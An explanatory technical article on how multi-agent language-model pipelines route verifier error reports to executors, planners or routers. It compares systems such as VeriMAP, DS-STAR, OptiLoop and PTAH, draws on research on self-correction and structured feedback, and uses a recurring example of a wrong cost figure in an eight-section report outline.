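# Sending error reports back to the planner in multi-agent language-model pipelines

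## The parts of a feedback loop between language-model agents

A multi-agent pipeline divides one job among several agents. Each agent is a language model with its own role and instructions and, often, tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The agents can be different models or copies of the same one. Builders use these pipelines to write long reports, repair software and answer questions that take many searches. Any agent can make a mistake, and an early mistake tends to affect later work because each agent builds on what earlier agents produced. A feedback loop sends information about a mistake back to an agent that can correct it.

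A planner turns the task into a plan, outline or specification for other agents to follow. An executor carries out one part of that plan, such as writing a section or a function. A verifier, which can be an ordinary program or another language model, checks the work against stated criteria. When a check fails, the verifier writes an error report that describes the failure for the agent that will correct it. Anything a stage produces, such as a plan, text, program or table, is an artefact. Upstream and downstream mean earlier and later in the pipeline, so the planner is upstream of the executors.

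*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called VeriMAP that has all of these parts. Its planner splits a task into subtasks, records which subtasks need the outputs of others, and writes the checks that each output must pass. Some checks are short Python programs, and others are plain-language instructions for a verifier model. A subtask fails if any of its checks fails. A failed Python check returns an error trace, which is the interpreter's record of where the program stopped, and a failed plain-language check returns an explanation. A coordinator runs the subtasks in order and passes outputs and error reports between the agents.

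An error report can also concern the plan itself. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), a verifier reads the plan before any executor starts. Its report has fixed fields for missing parts, steps the executor could not carry out, broken links between steps, a verdict and free-text feedback. The verifier approves by default and requests a revision only for a concrete defect that a different plan would fix. This report is more useful to the planner than the word "failed" alone, but no field specifically covers whether a figure in the plan is true.

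### Running once, or feeding errors back

The simplest pipeline runs once from start to end. The planner writes a plan, the executors carry it out, and the system combines and delivers the results. A verifier at the end of such a pipeline can accept the result, reject it or attach a warning, but it sends no report back to the planner or the executors. With a feedback loop, the verifier's report becomes an input to another round of work.

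Suppose a planner writes the outline for a report in eight sections, and eight executors write one section each. The outline wrongly puts the cost of a building programme at 84 million instead of the 48 million given in the source document. Five of the sections need the figure, and all five repeat it. A verifier then compares the finished sections with the source document and finds five apparent errors, all of which come from the one mistake in the outline.

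The executors in this example followed the planner's instructions and had little chance of detecting the problem. In VeriMAP, for instance, an executor receives the instructions for its subtask and the upstream outputs it needs, but not the original task. This keeps each subtask small enough for a cheaper model, but it leaves the executor with little information to check a number in its instructions against. VeriMAP's planner also writes the checks, so a wrong figure could end up in a check, which would then fail a section that has the correct number.

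### Three decisions inside one loop

"Going back to the planner" involves three choices that a builder can make separately, though people often speak of it as one.

One part of the feedback loop is who receives the error report. In the example, the report can go to the five executors whose sections contain the wrong figure, or to the planner whose outline supplied it.

Another part of the loop is what the recipient does to its artefact. It can make a local patch, which changes only the faulty part, or regenerate the whole artefact. A planner can correct one number in the outline or write a new outline, and an executor can replace 84 with 48 or rewrite its whole section.

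The remaining question is how much downstream work to rerun once the outline has changed. The system can rerun all eight sections, rerun only the five that use the figure, or leave the finished sections as they are, in which case the outline and the text disagree.

Replanning usually means revising or replacing the plan, then rerunning the stages that depend on it. Considering these choices separately makes complaints about replanning easier to trace to a cause. If replanning uses too much compute, the pipeline may be rerunning too many stages; a planner that corrects one number need not restart eight executors. If good passages disappear, regeneration is the more likely cause.

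VeriMAP is one example of how to settle all three. It reports a failure first to the executor, which by default gets up to three attempts and can see its earlier results. If the subtask still fails, the coordinator collects the record of what happened and the planner writes a revised plan. Execution then restarts from the beginning of the new plan, and the system allows up to five such rounds. For the eight-section report, this design would rerun everything, including the three sections that never used the figure.

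Xu and colleagues also measured the effect of replanning by running VeriMAP with and without it. Replanning raised accuracy from 31.1% to 40.5% on BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, and from 32.0% to 41.2% on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. They ran the same comparison on a simpler system whose verifier judged results using only the subtask's instruction. In that system, replanning left the programming score at 28.4% and raised the mathematics score from 23.6% to 29.0%. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the planner-written checks, which give the planner more information when it tries again. That seems plausible, but replanning both changes the plan and reruns every subtask, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

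*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do office and software work, describes their capabilities as "a cycle rather than a pipeline" and matches the correction to the size of the problem. A local defect calls for a local repair and a recheck, while a changed prerequisite calls for a revised plan and a check of the results downstream. In the survey's running example, a business report draws on a workbook, so revising the data affects the analysis, the charts and the slides. By the same rule, correcting a figure in the outline changes a prerequisite for five sections, all of which need at least a new check.

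### Four methods from 2023

Feedback loops between agents grew out of work on single models that correct themselves. Four methods from 2023 appear in nearly every later account. None had a separate planner, so there was little question of which agent should receive the error report. The methods differed in where the feedback came from and what it changed.

The simplest of the four is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which one model wrote a draft, commented on it and revised it, for up to four rounds. The feedback came from the model itself and changed the model's own draft. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, with especially large gains on tasks scored by which of two texts a reader preferred. Mathematics scores barely rose, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1%, because in 94% of cases ChatGPT's comment on its own solution was that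 everything looked good. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics grew to more than five points.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) routinely gave the model outside evidence. The model queried a search engine or ran its program in an interpreter, wrote a critique based on the results, and then revised its answer or program. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, this raised an OpenAI model's exact-match score from 44.2% to 50.0%. With the same prompts but no search engine, revision lowered the score to 42.0%. The tools mattered less on school mathematics, where ChatGPT gained 5.7 points with the interpreter and 4.5 without it.

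*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes self-debugging, a feedback loop in which the model revises a program. Feedback came from running the program, from unit tests (small checks with known correct outputs) and from the model's own explanation of its code. Accuracy rose by up to 12 percentage points where unit tests existed, and by two to three points on database queries, which had no tests.

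*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) came closest to sending a report back to a planner. After each attempt, the agent received a signal of success or failure, wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong, and kept that text in memory for the next attempt. The signal came from a simulated household, a simple rule that caught repeated actions, a comparison with the right answer, or tests the agent had written itself. The feedback changed the next attempt through this memory. In one household task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It looked for the mug first, failed, and noted that it should have found the lamp first. On the next attempt, it changed its plan to find the lamp first and succeeded.

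Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using 50 hard programming problems. The model alone solved 60% of them, and the full method solved 68%. Without the tests, the score fell to 52%, because the agent could no longer tell when its program was right and kept editing it. With the tests but without the written reflection, the score was 60%, the same as for the model alone. On these problems, the agent needed an account of what had gone wrong, as well as the test results, to repair its programs.

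### Correcting without outside information

Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues objected in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of the reported gains, including Reflexion's on question answering, had relied on the correct answers. The experimenters used those answers to decide when to stop revising, which prevented the model from changing a solution that was already right. A working system doesn't have the correct answers to check against.

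Huang and colleagues therefore tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer without outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Both models had improved on the same tests in runs where the researchers used the answer key to decide when to stop.

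Huang and colleagues also found that some of the apparent success of self-correction in one Self-Refine task came from fixing an unclear instruction, which matters to anyone who writes plans. The task required a sentence containing a long list of given words, and the feedback prompt stated this requirement more clearly than the original instruction did. When they moved the clearer wording into the instruction, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

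Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and reached much the same conclusion. They found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself works, except on tasks that suit it unusually well, such as those whose answers break down into parts the model can check one by one. Correction did work when models had reliable outside feedback or had been trained to correct themselves on a large scale.

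That exception has since grown. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found that self-correction removed about 66% of the errors on SAT problems, which are logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Revision turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases on these problems, compared with up to 13% on harder reasoning and knowledge tests, where the gains were smaller and less consistent.

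According to *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), models that write out long reasoning before they answer sometimes question and recheck an earlier step even when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Ordinary language models mostly correct themselves only after an open contradiction or a failed check. A wrong figure copied from an outline may produce neither, and the section that repeats it can be entirely consistent.

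*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports the broadest recent test, with 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Some other cases showed large gains, including 25.5 points in mathematics for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

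Two quantities explain much of this scatter. The repair rate is the chance that a round of revision makes a wrong artefact right, and the damage rate is the chance that it makes a right one wrong. Llama repaired 35% of its wrong answers and damaged 19% of its right ones. Its accuracy rose sharply because only 17% of its answers were right at first, so it had many to repair and few to damage. A model that started at 90% with the same two rates would lose nearly 14 points of accuracy, because it would gain 0.10 × 0.35 and lose 0.90 × 0.19. Unprompted revision is therefore more likely to lower accuracy when the first draft is better, which helps explain why GPT-4's accuracy fell in the 2023 tests.

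*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that most large models could repair a fault once it was pointed out, but had more trouble finding it themselves. The benchmark gave 34 models a thousand problems, from law essays to statistics, and marked the answers against checklists. When the models had to find their own faults, their scores barely changed over five turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the next request named the checklist items the answer had failed, most of the large models scored above 90% by the fifth turn. This somewhat overstates the benefit of feedback, because the feedback named the criteria that decided the score, and few verifiers in a working pipeline know so exactly what is missing. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that even a complete and correct report does not guarantee a good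 revision from every model.

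## Placing the checks and the routes back to the planner

After a failed check, the system can send the error report to the executor whose output failed, to the planner, or to a router, which is an agent or program that examines the failure and chooses where the correction should start. In the eight-section report with the wrong building cost, a router would have to trace five apparent errors to one line in the outline.

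An experiment to isolate the effect of the route would keep the failed outputs, error reports and number of model calls the same and change only where the report is sent. None of the papers on the systems below does this. Their results mostly show how much a feedback loop with one particular route helps.

### Returning the report to the executor

*SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Ezra Gafniel and colleagues, 2026) used the executor route for small changes to existing programs. A planner reads the user's instruction and the code, then writes an edit plan that contains no code. The plan specifies the functions and variables involved, where to make the change, exactly what to change and what must stay the same. An editor, the system's executor, applies those changes literally. A verifier then runs the program's tests.

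If a test fails, an ordinary program turns the test log into a short error report. The editor uses this report and the original plan to revise its code, for up to three iterations. The planner never receives the report, so the plan does not change.

Tarshish and colleagues tested SAFEdit on 445 tasks from EditBench, a collection of edits that developers requested in their own work. SAFEdit passed all the tests on its first try in 51.2% of tasks, and in 68.6% after revision. A single agent with the same model, the same tests and the same limit of three iterations reached 60.0%. SAFEdit needed at least three model calls per task, and five or six when the code needed revision. The final score came from the same tests that the loop used for feedback, so the editor had better feedback than most pipelines can offer.

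The remaining failures suggest the limits of this route. A model sorted them by cause. In English and Spanish, the most common cause was a misread instruction, such as deleting a function instead of adding a log statement to it. In Polish and Chinese, it was faulty code for the right change. Tarshish and colleagues acknowledge that some of the misreadings may have begun with the planner, but they didn't count how many. The editor can do little about those, because it is instructed to decide what to edit solely from the plan's list of changes.

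*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the plan unchanged, but it checks the work only at the end. It is built for everyday requests that can involve web searches, files and images. The system splits a request into up to six subtasks, carries them out in order and combines the results. A verifier then compares the combined result with the original request, the subtask answers and the attached files. If it finds a defect, a repair stage corrects that part without restarting the subtasks, and the verifier checks the result again.

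In one task, a user wanted a slide deck with revised text, a new image and one slide removed. The subtask that collected the text and image succeeded, but the one that edited the deck stopped with a file error. The verifier reported the missing deck, and the repair stage produced it from the material already collected. The plan was sound, so a new one would have added work without addressing the cause.

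Zheng and colleagues ran 104 tasks with and without dividing them into subtasks, and with and without the final check. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Configuration | Score | Average minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| No subtasks, no final check | 0.771 | 27.6 |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 38.1 |
| Final check and repair only | 0.804 | 29.7 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 |

Here, the final check raised the score as much as the subtask checks did while adding about two minutes instead of ten, but ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for some of that gain. With only the final check, the system repaired just 3.9% of tasks, or about four. Even if each repair had turned a score of zero into full marks, four repairs could have added only 3.8 points on a 100-point scale, and the measured gain was 3.3.

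With both parts switched on, 95 of the 104 tasks passed the final check at once. The other nine went to repair, after which six passed and three still failed. Only 58 tasks earned full marks, however, so the verifier must have passed at least 43 products that did not. The experiment varied whether the system checked and repaired its work, but did not test sending defects to the planner instead.

### Returning the report to the planner

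A planner can receive an error report before any executor has started. In *SciDataCopilot* (2026), a system that prepares scientific data, a reviewer compares the plan with the user's requirements, the available data and the available tools. It tells the planner in plain language what is wrong and why, and the two repeat this until the reviewer approves the plan or the system reaches a limit. Such a review can find a step that needs a missing dataset before the system runs it. Problems that appear only when a step runs need a later check.

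VeriMAP returns to the planner after execution. Its plan is a directed acyclic graph, in which each node is a subtask, arrows show which outputs each subtask needs, and no dependencies are circular. Each node holds an instruction, the names of its inputs and outputs, and its checks, which Xu and colleagues call verification functions.

The names matter when several executors share information. In the eight-section report, one node could read the building cost from the source document and output it as "building_cost", and five section nodes could list that variable as an input. The planner would not need to copy the number into five instructions, and it would be clear that a correction should start at the node that outputs the variable.

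The planner is prompted to write small checks that each test one thing. Python checks must cover the output's format, its correctness, and unusual cases such as empty lists. The verifier model that applies the plain-language checks has the same tools as the executor and must use them to confirm claims.

The coordinator then works through the graph one node at a time, reaching each node only after the nodes that supply its inputs. An executor has three attempts, each with up to 20 steps of reasoning and tool use. If all three fail, the problem goes to the planner.

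Xu and colleagues add very little to the planner's prompt at this point. The planner receives its original instructions again, the old plan, and a record of the inputs and outputs of the failed node and two generations of its ancestors (the nodes that supplied its inputs and the nodes that supplied theirs). It also receives a short instruction to write a new plan that addresses the previous issues. The planner has to infer what those issues were, and the record omits any output from three generations back. Xu and colleagues consider the choice of what to send unsettled, and suggest looking for error types or for patterns across the retries.

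One of their examples shows how a planner-written check can help even without replanning. An olympiad problem gives the equation (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0 and asks whether some value of x is never a solution, whatever the value of a. Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and the executor offered both as answers. But at x = −2 the numerator is also zero, and the original equation holds for every a. The planner's check for the last step substituted each candidate into the equation and rejected −2, and the executor then gave the correct answer, 2. The mistake occurred one step earlier and passed every check there. The last executor could correct it because its inputs included the equation from the first step.

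Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with single agents and simpler planning systems on five benchmarks. MultiHopRAG asks questions that require several news articles, HumanEval has short programming tasks, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. BigCodeBench-Hard and Olympiads are the harder programming and mathematics sets described earlier. All the planning systems used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the cheaper GPT-4o mini as the executor. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

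| System | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, GPT-4o mini | 61.2 | 81.1 | 27.0 | 90.0 | 25.0 |
| Single agent, GPT-4.1 | 68.4 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| Planner without a verifier | 67.0 | 78.9 | 28.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| Planner with a general verifier | 77.6 | 89.0 | 28.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| VeriMAP, one pass | 75.4 | 91.2 | 31.1 | 89.2 | 32.0 |
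| VeriMAP | 78.2 | 93.9 | 40.5 | 93.6 | 41.2 |

VeriMAP has the highest score in every column, though some of its leads over a single GPT-4.1 agent are small. It leads by two problems out of 500 on Olympiads and three tasks out of 74 on BigCodeBench-Hard. Planning without verification is a poor choice on GSM8K, where it scored more than 30 points below either single agent.

The results also depended on the choice of planner. With OpenAI's o3 as planner, VeriMAP solved 68.4% of the Olympiads problems, compared with 58.6% for o3 working alone. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, it answered 64.6% of the MultiHopRAG questions, compared with 84.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 working alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model already does a task very well, writing a good plan for other agents may be harder than doing the task.

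The replanning gains given earlier are relative to the one-pass version, which lacks executor retries as well as replanning. When a check failed in this version, the system passed the faulty output to the next node. The gain of 9.5 points on BigCodeBench-Hard (seven tasks) therefore combines the effects of executor retries and new plans. Xu and colleagues don't report a version with retries but no replanning, which would separate the two effects.

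The extra accuracy cost little. At the prices Xu and colleagues used, VeriMAP cost on the order of a tenth of a cent more per task than a single agent. In their breakdown, executors took the largest share of the cost, followed by verifiers and then the planner, even though the planner's model cost about 13 times as much per token. VeriMAP's planner cost more than the planner in the system with a general verifier, because it also had to write the checks. Its verifier cost much less on programming tasks, because a Python check runs without a model call.

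### Letting a router choose

*DS-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) puts a router inside a data-analysis system developed at Google Cloud and the Korean university KAIST. The planner writes the plan one step at a time. After each new step, a coding agent turns the plan so far into a program, the system runs it, and a verifier model judges whether the result is enough to answer the user's question. If it isn't, the router reads the plan, the question, the latest result and descriptions of the data files.

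If the router then classifies the plan as correct but incomplete, the planner adds a step. If it instead identifies a faulty step, the system deletes that step and every step after it. For example, a plan might load a table of payments, select the wrong year and then average the fees. If the router identifies the selection step as faulty, the system keeps only the loading step, and the planner writes a new second step.

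Nam and colleagues chose to delete faulty steps because revising them directly often produced overly complicated replacements, which the router rejected in the next round. The planner receives the shortened plan and the latest result when it writes the new step. Its listed inputs do not include the deleted step or a written explanation of what was wrong with it. This is close to independent resampling, except that the planner still receives the failed program's output.

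When a program crashes, a debugging agent receives the code, the error trace and the file descriptions, and corrects the program without changing the plan. The router handles programs that ran but did not answer the question. It has no option for a correct plan with faulty code, so when a program runs normally but carries out a step wrongly, a good step can be removed from the plan.

DS-STAR scored 45.2% on the hard tasks of DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark. Without the router, the planner could only add steps, and the score fell to 40.0%. On the easy tasks, it fell from 87.5% to 79.2%. The ability to remove a bad step therefore seems useful. But both versions sent every insufficient result to the planner, so the comparison doesn't show whether some of them should have gone to the coding agent instead.

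The system was limited to 20 rounds and used an average of 5.6 on hard tasks and 3.0 on easy ones. More than half of the easy tasks needed only the initial step, while 98% of the hard ones needed at least one further round. Since the planner writes one step at a time, many of these rounds would have extended an unfinished plan instead of correcting a mistake.

*OptiLoop* (Xu, Wang and Dinh, 2026) includes a router that can choose between the code and the plan. The system, at Amazon, writes programs that plan supplies for a vendor. Each program has to arrive at the same order quantities as a retailer's program, while both sides keep their costs and limits private. A coordinator proposes quantities and adjusts price signals until the two programs' quantities match. OptiLoop first turns a description of the vendor's business into a mathematical formulation, which serves as the specification,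 and then writes code from it.

The system runs the new program alone to find crashes and malformed outputs. It then runs the program briefly with a trusted retailer program and records how the new program responds to prices and proposed quantities. A diagnosis model uses this record and an inspection of the code to decide whether to accept the program, make a small code fix, or rewrite the formulation and generate new code from it. If the model decides to accept a program that failed a serious check, a fixed rule overrides the decision and sends the problem back to the formulation step.

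One test case shows why the joint run matters. The description included the cost of making each product and a weekly delivery of 25 units of every product to each of two warehouses. The model treated production as a source of supply in addition to these deliveries. Its program could therefore set production to zero, ship the delivered units and avoid the production cost. The program looked reasonable on its own because it ran without errors, respected its capacity limits and included a production cost in its objective.

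The error appeared when the system compared the program's results for small and large orders. A larger order should have raised the vendor's costs, but the program's output showed the vendor better off. The diagnosis model sent the problem back to the formulation, and the new version removed the extra source of supply and applied the production cost to the units shipped. Its objective value matched the reference. When the system only inspected the code, the value remained 89.9% away from the reference.

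Across 40 test cases, programs that went through only local checks matched the reference in 66% of runs. Adding the joint run, diagnosis and repair raised the match rate to 80%, but also raised the average number of model calls from 3.6 to 6.7. A memory of mistakes from separate training cases raised the match rate to 93% and reduced the calls to 4.9. No version was limited to code fixes or to new formulations, so it is unknown how much choosing between them helps. The method also needs a trusted partner program, which many new pipelines lack.

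### Checking each stage or only the end

Early checks limit how far an error can spread. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses them in PTAH, a system that writes illustrated research reports. A planner writes the outline and specifies what images the report needs. A verifier checks the plan's format with fixed rules, then uses a model to judge whether the sections cover the question and fit together. A plan that fails goes back for revision.

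A separate researcher then collects evidence and images for each section. The verifier checks whether the sources support the claims, whether the numbers and references agree, and whether the images suit the section. It returns a failed package to the researcher that produced it. The writer composes the report only after this check, and the report then goes through further rounds of revision for its text, images and layout.

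When Zhang and colleagues removed the verifier, 14 of 100 tasks failed during planning because of unreadable output, repetition or incorrect tool calls. Another 18 failed during research, which left 68 finished reports. Citation accuracy was 30.3% in those reports, compared with 87.5% for the full system. The full system averaged 12.8 searches per task, compared with 5.1 without the verifier, partly because failed checks led researchers to look for more evidence. The experiment supports checking before the end, but it can't show which route was best because it removed the checks and the returns together.

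In PTAH, once the plan has passed its check, a failed research package goes back to a researcher and never to the planner. For the eight-section report, a researcher might find the correct cost of 48 million in a source, but PTAH has no step for correcting the 84 million in the outline. Stage checks need a way to reopen an earlier stage if later evidence contradicts its output.

A check at the end covers the whole product, so it can catch two sections that disagree, or a requested file that is missing even though every subtask succeeded. By then, though, the system has already done all the work that depended on the error. OptiLoop's warehouse example also shows that a program can pass every separate check and fail only in use. For most pipelines, it makes sense to check the plan and any output that several later stages will use, and then to check the finished product against the original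 request. Checking every small output as well is harder to justify unless the check takes almost no time or computation.

### Using code or a model as the verifier

VeriMAP's results show how much the verifier affects the use of the route back to the planner. In the system with a general verifier, which checked outputs against the subtask's instruction, 28.4% of the final BigCodeBench-Hard programs were correct, and the verifier had passed all of the 71.6% that were wrong. That system averaged only 1.07 planning rounds per task, compared with 1.85 for VeriMAP.

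This suggests that replanning brought no gain in that system because the general verifier hardly ever started it, which is a simpler explanation than the poorer feedback that Xu and colleagues point to. A route to the planner has no effect on errors that the verifier passes.

On the same benchmark, VeriMAP's stricter checks rejected correct programs in 21.6% of tasks, whereas the general verifier rejected none. VeriMAP's checks also passed wrong programs in 23.0% of tasks. On Olympiads, they passed wrong answers in 55.4% of tasks, even though most of the checks there were Python code. Code applies a test the same way each time, but the planner still had to choose a test that would expose the error.

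Checking only that a program runs without crashing is an especially weak test. When Nam and colleagues replaced DS-STAR's verifier model with this check, accuracy on hard tasks fell from 45.2% to 34.7%. That version also wrote its whole plan at once, so the weaker check caused only some of the drop.

The two kinds of check often find different problems. In 13 of OptiLoop's test cases, local checks alone did not produce a correct program. Adding an inspection of the code fixed four of these, adding evidence from the joint run fixed five, and adding both fixed eight, including two that neither had fixed alone.

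In a report pipeline, code works well for checks with an exact answer, such as whether a required section exists, a link opens or a figure matches the source. A model is more useful for judging whether a passage answers its question or whether a source supports a claim. The expected value in a code check should come from the source document, so that a wrong figure in the outline doesn't end up in the check.

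### Setting the number of retries before replanning

The systems limit retries very differently. SAFEdit gives its editor up to three iterations and then stops. VeriMAP allows three attempts under each of up to five plans, so a subtask could take 15 attempts. DS-STAR goes to its router after every insufficient result, without first asking the coding agent to try again. Nam and colleagues compared limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20 rounds for DS-STAR, and accuracy on hard tasks rose with each increase. Nobody compared different numbers of executor retries before replanning.

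A few retries can help distinguish a faulty plan from an executor failure. Suppose 10% of subtasks have a fault in the plan that makes every attempt fail, and an executor with a sound plan fails 30% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the plan is at fault is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30), or about 27%. After three failures, it is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30³), or about 80%. It would therefore usually make sense to retry after one failure and check the plan after three.

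The calculation assumes that attempts under a sound plan fail independently. But the same model sees its earlier attempt and may repeat the mistake, so the 80% figure overstates how strongly three failures count against the plan. Xu and colleagues faced this problem when they trained a planner on pairs of successful and failed plans. They had to discard pairs in which the plans were too similar, because a chance error by the executor could explain the difference in outcome. The trained planner gained 3.7 points on Olympiads and lost 13.4 on MultiHopRAG.

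A faulty check can also make every attempt fail. If the planner wrote the check, as in VeriMAP, the planner should receive the report even when the instruction was sound. The replanning prompt should then allow for a mistake in the check, or the planner may change the instruction unnecessarily to satisfy it.

Retrying a fixed number of times also makes no use of what the verifier has found. If the error report shows that an executor copied 84 million from its instructions while the source gives 48 million, another attempt under the same plan will probably waste a call, so the system can send the report straight to the planner. For a crash caused by a missing bracket, it can send the report back to the executor and leave the plan unchanged.

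## Writing an error report the planner can act on

A planner has to decide what to change using only the task, its own plan and the error report. VeriMAP's replanning prompt contains the inputs and outputs around the failed subtask but no explanation of what was wrong with them, so the planner has to infer it. A more useful report gives the location of the fault, the values the verifier observed and expected there, the evidence for its judgement, and the version of the artefact it checked.

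For the wrong building cost in the eight-section report, it could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Failed check | The building cost must match the source document |
| Location | Outline, line 14; repeated in sections 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 |
| Observed value | 84 million |
| Expected value | 48 million |
| Evidence | Source document, page 12, cost table, row "Total building cost" |
| Version checked | Outline version 2; section drafts version 1 |

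The verifier found five errors in the finished sections, but one report covers them all because they share the same wrong value. The report lists the outline under "Location" because the verifier in this example also compared the outline with the source. If it had compared only the sections, the report should have listed those five errors without naming a cause.

When a check would accept several answers, the report can list them as admissible alternatives. For example, if a plan calls for a dataset that doesn't exist, the report can list the datasets that do.

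### Listing what the check would accept

Ray and Goyal (2026) tested how much each part of a report helps in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*. They used TextWorld, a program that generates text-based games, to make 50 games, each with three rooms, four objects and a goal that took two steps to reach. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the game ran it from the beginning. If the plan failed, the model received feedback and tried again, with at most four model calls per game. Every retry prompt included the rejected plan.

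In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The raw error message gave only the command's index (1, counting from zero) and the fact that it was not admissible in the current state of the game. Another version of the feedback included the location and the rejected command, "open chest". The fullest version also listed 12 commands the game would have accepted at that point. With that list, the model replaced "open chest" with a command to examine the chest, then took the spork and won.

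Ray and Goyal gave the full information in prose or as JSON, a format with named fields that programs can read easily. The table shows how many of the 50 games each model solved.

| Feedback after a failure | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error message | 14 | 8 |
| Location and observed value | 18 | 9 |
| Location, observed value and alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| Location, observed value and alternatives, in JSON | 36 | 29 |

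Excluding games the models won on the first call, before they had received any feedback, raw messages led to six wins for Qwen and two for Llama. Reporting the location and observed value led to seven and one, and the full JSON report led to 27 and 22. The alternatives therefore account for nearly all of the gain.

The location can still matter in other cases. Here, adding the location and observed value mostly repeated what the model already had, because the raw message included the number of the failed command and the retry prompt included the plan. In a long report, a planner told only that "a cost is wrong" would have to search for it.

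Prose worked about as well as JSON, although the JSON version needed fewer calls (130 instead of 147 for Qwen, and 149 instead of 161 for Llama). The JSON version also included a fixed error label, so the format may not explain the difference. JSON is still convenient when a program has to read the location and route the report.

More attempts helped little without better information. Ray and Goyal also tried limits of two, six and eight calls on 15 of the games. With raw messages, Qwen solved four games and Llama solved two, whether the limit was four, six or eight calls. With the full report, Llama solved nine games with a limit of four calls and 11 with a limit of six.

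The experiment used small, compressed models and very short plans, and the game could list legal moves automatically. With a goal only two steps away, a list of 12 legal moves may have reduced the planning the models had to do. The list mainly helped the models write valid plans. With the prose version, Qwen failed to solve 15 games, but only two of those attempts ended in an illegal command. No verifier can list every acceptable outline for a report. Correcting a wrong figure is easier because the source document contains the only value the check would accept.

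The contents of an error report make no difference when the check misses the fault. Ray and Goyal also ran 15 HumanEval programming tasks to see where feedback stops helping. The verifier could run one visible test per task, and the other tests stayed hidden until final scoring. Qwen's first program passed the visible test in all 15 tasks, so it never received feedback. One of those programs failed a hidden test, and the final score was 14 out of 15 with every version of the feedback.

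### Including the rule behind the check

Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, studied a setting where error messages often lacked the expected value. Models wrote programs in Terraform, a language for setting up cloud services such as storage and databases. Each program went through three checks: one of its syntax and argument names, one of its dependencies, and a policy check of whether it met the intent of the task. After a failure, the model received the error and tried again, up to four attempts in total.

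On 186 tasks, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 70.4% to 84.4% and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's from 45.7% to 62.9%. GPT-4o fixed errors either quickly or not at all, passing 83% of the tasks within two attempts and using all four on another 16%.

The most common fault left in Qwen's programs was a made-up argument name, which caused 27 of the 69 remaining failures. The error message identified the argument as unexpected but didn't include the correct name. Jouini points out that this kind of message shows the model its mistake without showing how to fix it. A model that doesn't know the correct name has to guess again when it retries.

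The policy check had a similar problem. GPT-4o still failed this check on 14 tasks after its retries. When Jouini put the text of the policy into the prompt, 11 of the 14 passed. The policies for those 11 tasks required particular labels, such as a storage bucket named "example", that were missing from the task descriptions. The other three failures came from faults in the benchmark, including two self-contradictory policies.

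Jouini treats the added policy text as a way to diagnose failures, since a working system may not be able to show a model its exact test. But the result suggests that a report should state the rule whenever possible. Suppose a verifier requires all costs in 2024 prices and the outline never mentions this. A report that reads only "Wrong cost in section 3" could lead the planner to substitute another figure that isn't in 2024 prices. If the report includes the rule, the planner can add it to the outline for every section that gives a cost.

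Jouini also found that GPT-4o's policy failures rose from nine to 14 during repair, as programs that had failed an earlier check reached the policy check for the first time. When checks can run independently, it makes sense to run them all before sending the report, so that the planner doesn't have to revise the outline separately for each fault.

### Supporting the report with evidence

A verifier can also be wrong about the expected value. *ORSMT* (2026), a paper on checking programs that solve optimisation problems, includes a case in which a verifier rejected a correct minimum cost of 34. The verifier claimed to have a better alternative, but the costs it listed for that alternative add up to 37. Because the report included those costs, adding them up exposed the mistake. Without them, the planner might have looked for a cheaper solution that didn't exist.

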